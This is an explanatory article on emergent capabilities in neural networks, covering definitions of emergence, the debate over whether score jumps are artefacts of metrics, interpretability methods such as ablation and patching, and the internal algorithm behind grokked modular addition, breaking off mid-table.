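# Emergent capabilities in neural networks and the formation of internal algorithms

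## What are an emergent capability and an internal algorithm?

An emergent capability is an ability that larger or more trained neural networks have and smaller or less trained ones lack. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance, and the people who train a network often learn what it can do only by testing it.

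Three-digit addition is a standard example of an emergent capability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures from the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), in which a language model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. The last increase is a jump, meaning a sudden rise in a measured score, whatever its cause. Researchers disagree about the cause. The scoring may make a steady improvement look sudden, the largest network may contain a procedure for adding that the others lack, or the procedure may have developed slowly and begun to improve the score only late. Such a procedure counts as an internal algorithm, or mechanism, when identifiable parts of the network carry it out, it produces the right output, and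 researchers can test it by interfering with those parts.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Each update is called a step. A training run takes many thousands of steps on all kinds of text, in which three-digit sums appear only occasionally.

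Training lowers a quantity called the loss, or log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For a text of two tokens, with natural logarithms:

- early in training, probabilities 0.5 and 0.1: loss = (0.69 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.50
- later in training, probabilities 0.8 and 0.4: loss = (0.22 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.57

The perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, falls here from about 4.5 to 1.8. A perplexity of 4.5 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

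Because the loss is an average over all text, one skill can change greatly while the loss barely moves. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The overall loss then drops by 0.000045, which is too little to see on a plot.

The average loss changes so regularly that researchers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, relating it to the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power spent on training. A common form is L = E + a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is computing power, a and b are constants fitted to a series of runs, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. Jumps on single tasks attracted so much attention because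 the loss curves did not predict them.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a training run. A random seed is the number that determines a run's random starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs that differ only in their seed have the same design and use the same text. Pythia, a family of openly available language models, comes with many of both. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

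### Circuits, and how to test them

The language models in this debate are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it assigns shares that add up to one to that token and the ones before it, then copies information from those positions in proportion to their shares. In matrix form, the head's output is S·V, where S holds the shares (the attention pattern) and V holds the information available at each position.

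Heads can work together. For example, a text might count from 1 to 9, start again at 1 and reach 8. One head can add to each token information about the token before it. A second head, in a later layer, can then use this information to find the earlier token that followed an "8" and copy it, which gives "9". The second head is called an induction head. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, which is the set of network parts that carries out one computation.

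Researchers can easily mistake correlated activity for a circuit. A head may be active whenever the model adds correctly and still contribute nothing to the answer, so researchers test a proposed circuit by changing the model's activity. In an ablation, they remove a part's activity, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and check whether the behaviour goes away. They can also ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. If the circuit is complete, the behaviour should survive.

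Patching replaces a part's activity with activity recorded in another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer carries "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the second layer combines it with "Peace". One run uses a clean prompt, which contains the phrase, and the other uses a corrupted prompt, which does not. Putting clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer. Only the neuron is sufficient, because the head or either word alone supplies only half of what the neuron needs. Putting corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether a part is necessary, and the head, the neuron and both words all are. A researcher who ran only the first test would therefore find the neuron and miss the rest of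 the circuit.

The outcome also depends on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation, including the kind of part to ablate, the replacement value and the token positions, and finds that earlier studies combined them in many ways. The claim that a circuit causes a behaviour is therefore shorthand for a result under one particular intervention, and it is better supported when several interventions give the same result.

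Patching also works between checkpoints, which makes it useful for studying sudden learning. Baherwani and colleagues took two consecutive checkpoints of a Pythia model, one from just before it acquired an ability and one from just after. In selected heads of the earlier checkpoint, they replaced the attention pattern S with the later checkpoint's pattern and left V unchanged. This recovered most of the later performance, which is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns, at least for the elementary tasks and small models they tried.

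### Three definitions of emergence

The general idea comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that knowing the laws that govern a system's parts is not enough to work out how a large collection of those parts will behave, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this idea to AI. He defined emergence as a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, and kept the term "phase transition" for cases where the change is also sharp, as when a lump of uranium reaches critical mass. An equally deep change can be gradual, such as the division of labour in a growing population. By this definition, a series of models that went from no skill at addition to reliable skill would show emergence even if accuracy rose only a few points with each increase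 in size.

Wei and colleagues started from Steinhardt's wording and narrowed it. Their short definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and that plotted scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance, which restores the sharpness missing from the short definition. They date three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model series, to 13 billion parameters. By the figures above, a model of that size gets only 8% of sums right, but this is already far above the success rate of blind guessing, about one in a thousand. Someone who wanted a usable calculator would date the ability to a much larger model. The threshold is also not a fixed property of the ability, as Wei and colleagues say that better training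 data may lower it.

Krakauer and colleagues, who work in complex systems and neuroscience, think that most of this literature misuses the word "emergence". In their field, it means that a system has reorganised so that fewer, coarser variables now predict its behaviour. Their model case is fluid dynamics, which describes water by its bulk properties, ignores the individual molecules, and doesn't require an abrupt change. For a language model, they want both success at the task and new coarse-grained representations inside the network that account for the success. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation that comes with scale, a critical transition, compressed internal representations that the network actually uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalisation to different tasks.

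Applied to addition, their demand has a concrete meaning. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A network could in principle store a great many of the answers one by one, or cover them with a patchwork of special cases. It could also represent digits and carries, and then a small table of digit sums and one rule for carrying would do for all of them. Only in the second case is there a coarser description that makes the details unnecessary. The definitions part company over hypothetical cases like these:

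| What happens with three-digit addition | Steinhardt | Wei and colleagues | Krakauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy leaps at one size; inside is a patchwork of stored cases | Emergent, and a phase transition | Emergent | Not emergent |
| Accuracy rises steadily with size; inside is a carrying procedure | Emergent, no phase transition | Not emergent, since the trend predicted it | Emergent |
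| Accuracy leaps at one size; inside is a carrying procedure | Emergent, and a phase transition | Emergent | Emergent |

The definition of Krakauer and colleagues therefore includes a case that the 2022 definition excludes, so it is not simply a stricter version. They also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish that a network has reorganised internally. For example, a program may do nothing until its last control loop is in place and then work at once, and in their view that discontinuity does not make the improvement emergent. They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas, and they hold that language models show at most emergent capability.

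Applying their standard requires access to a network's internals, and for most reported jumps nobody has done this analysis. The looser definition is practical for a first survey of abilities, but it can't be used to determine what produced them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, offers a working compromise called mechanistic emergence. It requires that the larger system have a mechanism different in kind from the smaller one's, that the mechanism account for the score, and that interventions support this. Ablating the mechanism should remove the ability, and patching it in should restore it.

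### Size and training time

The monograph also defines an ability as a number, A(s), which is the average score of model s on questions from a stated distribution, under a stated scoring rule. The letter s can stand for size, in which case each point on the curve is a different finished model, or for training time, in which case all the points are checkpoints of one model. Many arguments about emergence switch from one meaning of s to the other.

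A capability that appears abruptly during training may or may not appear abruptly as model size increases, depending on when training stops. For example, three models might each learn to add abruptly, the small one at step 200,000, the medium one at step 100,000 and the large one at step 50,000. If every run stops at step 143,000, the small model cannot add and the other two can, so a plot of score against model size shows a jump. If training continues to step 250,000 with the same learning curves, all three models get full marks and the plot is flat.

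The reverse inference fails too. Some tasks need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer with too few layers cannot solve at a given difficulty, however its answers are scored. The ability is then missing below a certain size for a structural reason, but this does not show whether a network with enough layers learns the task suddenly or over half its training run.

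The size axis is also the cruder of the two. Model families come in a handful of sizes, and a jump from 13 to 175 billion parameters leaves a more than thirteenfold range unmeasured, so a steep line there is weak evidence that the transition is narrow. Size can also be measured in several ways, including parameter count and the computing power used in training. Wei and colleagues point out that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher but used a similar amount of computing power in training. The point where an ability seems to begin can therefore depend on which measure is used to order the models.

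### Four things that may be sudden

On either axis, "the model suddenly learned to add" can refer to four different events.

The first is a change in the score. Suppose a model has to complete 347 + 285 with a single token, and only its most probable answer is scored. At one checkpoint it assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct answer, "632", and 0.22 to "622". At the next it assigns 0.24 and 0.21. The score goes from zero to one, although the probability of the correct answer has risen by only 0.04. A threshold metric like this one, which counts only fully correct answers, can make gradual improvement look sudden, and critics have argued that many well-known jumps are artefacts of this kind. Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability that looks sudden under a binary metric and continuous under a finer one should still count as emergent. It can under Steinhardt's usage, but it is hard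 to say whether it does under Wei and colleagues' wording.

The probability of a correct answer can itself jump, in which case a continuous metric, one that changes with that probability, also shows the jump. Baherwani and colleagues report this for a repetition task in Pythia, where the probability of the correct token stays very small and then rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of a Pythia run, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is less than 1% of the run, so the rise could still be gradual within that interval.

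An internal algorithm can form at a different pace from the change in a network's output. A procedure for carrying in addition might form slowly during training but have no effect on the output until its last connection is in place, when the probability of a correct answer suddenly jumps. It might also form quickly and change that probability very little, because the network was already getting most answers right using stored cases. Grokking, in which some small networks succeed late and seemingly suddenly on examples they have not seen, became a test case because researchers could examine the inside of those networks.

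The last item is the chance that a given training run acquires the mechanism at all. This is a probability over runs, not the probability that one finished model assigns to a token. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, while the most common result jumped. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have got a failure at one size and a success at the next, and reported a threshold. The team did find a real minimum size, below which no run succeeded, but it was smaller than the size at which the most common result jumped.

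These four can change in almost any combination, and a plot of scores shows only the first. The main question about emergent capabilities is which of the other three changed when the score jumped, and how fast: whether the probability of a right answer rose as abruptly as the score, whether a new mechanism formed at that moment or had been forming for some time, and whether a larger model makes the mechanism possible or only makes a training run more likely to produce it.

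## How much of the sudden progress comes from the way it is scored?

The debate began with sudden jumps in language models' scores, which are calculated in several steps from the probabilities the models produce. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these steps caused many of the jumps. They were probably right about the most famous jump, in GPT-3's arithmetic. Their explanation fits multiple-choice exams less well, and it doesn't cover what happens inside a network.

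### The jumps reported in 2022

Wei and colleagues collected most of the early examples. Many involve few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few questions with answers and the model has to answer a new question in the same format. Many of the tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. The table lists five examples, with model sizes in billions of parameters. The last column shows how many times larger the successful model was than the next smaller model in the same family.

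| Task | Family | At or near chance | Above chance | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 | 13 | 2 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 175 | 13 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Chinchilla | 7 | 70 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 7 | 280 | 39 |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 62 | 540 | 9 |

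Nobody scored a model inside these gaps, so Gopher's rise on TruthfulQA, to more than 20 points above chance, may have been gradual.

The Word in Context benchmark shows how people can misjudge a flat curve. GPT-3 scored no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected this was because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

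Some techniques also started to work only once a model reached a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, improved LaMDA's answers to mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters or more. Training LaMDA to write out its working for 8-digit addition helped from 40 million parameters. Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds improved suddenly. They classed several tasks called "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly and one called "modified arithmetic" as improving suddenly. Jason Wei separately listed 137 emergent abilities.

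Wei and colleagues themselves suspected that the scoring made progress look sudden. For six BIG-bench tasks, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers. The loss improved steadily as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, even though these models all scored near chance. On three of the tasks, however, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at about the size where the score began to rise sharply, so the change was not only in the score.

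### From steady gains to a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues expressed the suspicion as a formula. They start with a family of models whose loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law, (N/c)^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. The power law is only an example, and another smooth decline would work as well. The probability of the correct token is p = e^(−loss), which rises steadily towards 1 as N grows.

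Now let the answer be L tokens long, with each token right independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is p^L. This is the expected score under a threshold metric called exact match. For a five-token answer:

| Probability p that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match, p^5 | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
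| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to its exact-match score, and raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each increase lowers the expected number of wrong tokens by one. That number is close to the token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to change, insert or delete to correct the answer.

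Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.3 gets about one five-token answer in 400 completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and a reader who saw that score would conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a per-digit accuracy for GPT-3 on three-digit addition, where it scored 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer has four digits, all equally likely to be right and independent of one another, the probability of getting a digit right is the fourth root of the score, or 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. Growth in exact match sped up from about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models to about 19 between the last two, while growth in per-digit accuracy slowed from about 19 points per doubling to about 11. On these assumptions,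 the acceleration that made the result famous comes entirely from the scoring, though per-digit accuracy still improves greatly with size.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that digit errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape. If a model always got either the whole sum right or every digit wrong, exact match would equal p, and the scoring would create no artefact. Real addition errors probably fall between this case and full independence, because a missed carry can spoil one digit or several.

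In the formula for exact match, e^(−L·(N/c)^(−a)), the answer length L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/a). A longer answer therefore shifts the curve towards larger models on the plots' logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. Progress on longer sums looks more sudden because the available models cover the flat bottom of the curve, while for one-token answers the same models are already well up the slope.

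### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's API, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on long answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the team rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes answered correctly, and did so more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts.

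Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because the plot with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, makes the opposite complaint about exact match, which gives an answer with one wrong digit the same score as complete nonsense. Both complaints are fair, and neither scoring rule measures how far the answer is from the truth. But Schaeffer and colleagues needed only a measure that moves in step with the model's output probabilities, and edit distance roughly does that. A bigger weakness is that they had only four models, with a 26-fold gap between the last two, and a smooth curve and a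 steep one can fit four points equally well.

Their next test used published BIG-bench results. They calculated an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the difference between the best and worst results by the typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics had high scores. In Wei's hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability.

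Berti and colleagues object that the cut-off for a high emergence score, 100, is far too strict. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump. The objection doesn't affect the 92%, since people assigned those labels by eye, but that figure would be striking only if the two metrics accounted for far less than 92% of the scoring to begin with. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn of coincidence. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million), and a few will show a jump by luck.

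The vision experiments are the cleanest, because the team could choose the metric in advance and deliberately create a jump. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly at some cut-offs. Similarly, transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but seemed to jump when they had to get several in a row right. These results show that a metric can produce a jump from smooth improvement, but not that the jumps in language models arose this way.

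Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Stanford HAI's article on the work has a bolder heading, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond anything they tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested and repeats a simplified version of the argument, contrasting jumpy accuracy with underlying measures that follow a smooth power law. That law is well established for the loss on all text, but it is an assumption for the loss on the answers to one particular task, and the elbows in LaMDA's loss are a reason to doubt it.

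### Metrics with partial credit

A common reply to the metric argument is that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three text-generation tasks with every metric BIG-bench supplied for them, and all the curves still jumped. Berti and colleagues cite such cases, including modified arithmetic and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, as evidence that some abilities emerge regardless of the metric.

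A jump under a metric that gives partial credit is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it seems, because such a metric can still have a threshold. BLEU, a standard measure for translations, compares runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four results. A perfect three-word answer contains no run of four words, so one of the results is zero, which makes the whole score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. A version of ROUGE, which scores summaries, also fell steeply.

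A jump in loss is better evidence of sudden progress, because loss has no threshold of its own. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of their facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share it began to learn them, and there was a similar threshold in model size. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text. The two clusters of training runs that Zhao and colleagues found also still appear under a continuous metric.

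### Multiple-choice exams

The formula p^L can't explain a jump on MMLU, because the model picks one of four options and has no long string of tokens to get right. Wei and colleagues made this objection before the mirage paper appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grading has its own threshold. With two options, a question goes from no points to full points when the probability of the correct option passes 0.5.

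That explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. If the questions passed their thresholds at different model sizes, the average would climb gradually. For the average to jump, many questions have to pass their thresholds at about the same size, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines how a multiple-choice score is calculated. The model first assigns a probability to every text it might write, including each of the listed options. The researcher then discards everything except those options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

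The team followed these steps for five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how well each quantity correlated with the computing power used in training on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power on about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions reached that level. Converting the scores to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

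Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. If the correct option out of four has probability 0.4, the model gets the point when the other three have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has all of the remaining 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude.

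Probabilities on right and wrong options also tend to rise together. A larger model might learn that a question about which organ makes bile calls for the name of an organ, and make "liver", "kidney", "spleen" and "lung" each ten times more probable. Its loss on the correct answer would improve greatly, but it would be no better at choosing among the four. So a falling loss with a flat score doesn't always mean hidden progress at the task. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, where loss improved on the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and the two losses diverged only at the model size where the scores rose. Even a continuous measure of telling right answers from wrong ones therefore started to improve late, although one of the three tasks had only 32 questions.

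### Ability plotted against loss

Model size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text with less total computing power. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted performance against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested intermediate checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of the same text.

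Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

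To test the metric argument, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. One was the probability of the correct option, which stayed flat until the same loss, then started to rise. The other was the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. It improved before the tipping point, which on its face supports Schaeffer and colleagues.

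Du and colleagues explain how a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model learning any answers. A model that has learned nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Another model that has learned nothing might give 0.7 to a random option and 0.1 to each of the others. It would score 0.12 the quarter of the time that it was right and 1.32 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. If it became less confident and gave each option 0.25, its score would fall to 0.75. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the tipping point.

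Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps vanish under a continuous metric. But Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models give less extreme probabilities, so some of the smooth improvement may have come from falling overconfidence. By Berti and colleagues' count, the test also covered only three tasks, one of which had no jump to begin with.

Du and colleagues have good evidence that the tipping point on the two exam benchmarks is not an artefact of scoring by accuracy. They did not repeat the test with a continuous measure on the maths problems, which they scored only by exact match. Once loss falls below 2.2, scores climb gradually rather than leaping, so "absent, then present" describes the result better than "sudden". The 2.2 figure is also specific to their training text and tokeniser, which limits its use for forecasting.

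### Examples in the prompt

Another possible explanation is that the larger models acquired one general ability, in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to do better without any change to the weights. Many of the 2022 results used prompts with solved examples, so the dozens of apparently new abilities may have been this one ability applied to dozens of tasks.

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether emergent abilities depend on solved examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, they ran models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without those examples. Almost all the emergent abilities disappeared, and the models did only slightly better than guessing. The two exceptions were a quiz on Hindu mythology, which mainly requires memory, and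 a task on the grammar of nonsense words, which requires formal knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) improves performance in general but doesn't produce real reasoning.

The experiment shows that these models needed the examples, but not why. Examples can teach a model a task, but they can also just show what kind of answer the tester wants, and a model that can already do the task may fail without them. The models are also old, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion applies to later ones such as OpenAI's o3, which do well on hard science and mathematics questions. Even if Lu and colleagues are right that in-context learning explains many of the jumps, they have not explained how in-context learning itself appears, whether suddenly or gradually.

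### Thousands of models at once

Most of this evidence comes from a few model families with a handful of sizes each. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) instead uses the scores of 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, from January 2024. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, and each had results on six benchmarks. The paper fits a curve of score against size for each benchmark, allowing for some designs to score higher than others overall.

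They found that scores generally rose with size up to about 7 billion parameters and became erratic after that, with no long flat stretch followed by a jump. On TruthfulQA, the largest models scored lower than the smallest. Sun and Wang later extended the work in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis* (2025), which adds 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks. According to Berti and colleagues, none of the twelve benchmarks had a sharp transition. On the harder ones, gains became unpredictable only above about 84 billion parameters, and scores fell on three of them. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

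The 1,186 models amount to far fewer than 1,186 independent experiments. More than half belong to the Llama family, and 63% are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing model further.

Pooling model families also hides jumps. If one family learned to answer exam questions at 3 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, because the first had trained on more text, the combined curve would rise gradually even though each family had improved suddenly. The statistical method allows for families that score higher or lower throughout, but not for families that improve at different sizes, and it fits smooth curves, which tend to blur sudden changes. Even so, the fitted curve for MMLU did not rise over the smallest fifth of the models, which had fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters. The analysis is good evidence against a universal size at which abilities appear, but weak evidence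 about how they develop within any one family.

### Where a smooth probability stops being informative

For many uses, exact match is the right metric. A calculator that gets 90% of digits right gets only 59% of five-digit answers right. If a program has 100 lines and each is independently correct with probability 0.99, the whole program is correct 37% of the time. Raising the probability for each line to 0.999 brings this to 90%, which makes a mostly useless model mostly reliable. The same holds for a harmful task that fails if any step goes wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and add that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. Their argument makes such a jump easier to anticipate for someone who knows how likely the model is to get each step right and how that probability is changing, but people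 who use the model still experience the jump.

A smooth probability is also a poor guide to the mechanism. Adding two three-digit numbers may require a carry from the units, the tens, the hundreds, any combination of these, or none, which makes eight patterns. One network might learn the procedure for each pattern abruptly, one after another during training. Its average probability of a correct digit would rise in up to eight small steps, which could look like a smooth curve if it were measured at only a few checkpoints. A second network might gradually build one general procedure for carrying and improve on all the patterns together. Both networks could have the same average probability at every checkpoint, and no metric computed from that average could distinguish them. A researcher would have to score the eight patterns separately or examine the networks' internals.

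## What forms inside a small network that suddenly learns modular addition?

Researchers have examined the internal workings of sudden learning most thoroughly in small transformers trained on modular addition. The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Hours on a clock work this way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The networks fit their training examples early, fail on almost all other examples for thousands of training steps, and then start getting them right within a fairly short time. The algorithm that produces these correct answers forms gradually during the thousands of steps before they appear.

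### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues named the pattern in their 2022 paper *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables for operations such as modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on a random part of each table and tested it on the rest.

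Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Test loss got worse between about step 100 and step 100,000, so most practitioners would have stopped the run long before it succeeded.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was the most helpful change to the training method. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes tested. On some operations, the network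 never generalised. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. The network was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained to add numbers modulo 113. The training set contained about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%), and each of the 40,000 training steps used the whole set.

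The algorithm places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 round a circle and adds their angles. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, counting from 0 up to p goes round the circle k times, so each number is w = 2πk/p radians further on than the last. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, at frequency 1:

1. The input weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle. The number 5 is at 257° and the number 4 at 206°.
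2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This adds the angles. The result, 463°, is the same point as 103°, where the number 2 is, so the circle does the wrapping round.
3. The output weights compare this point with every candidate answer c, using cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The result is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
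4. The results for the different frequencies add up to the candidate's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

Using two frequencies makes the right answer stand out more:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
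| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

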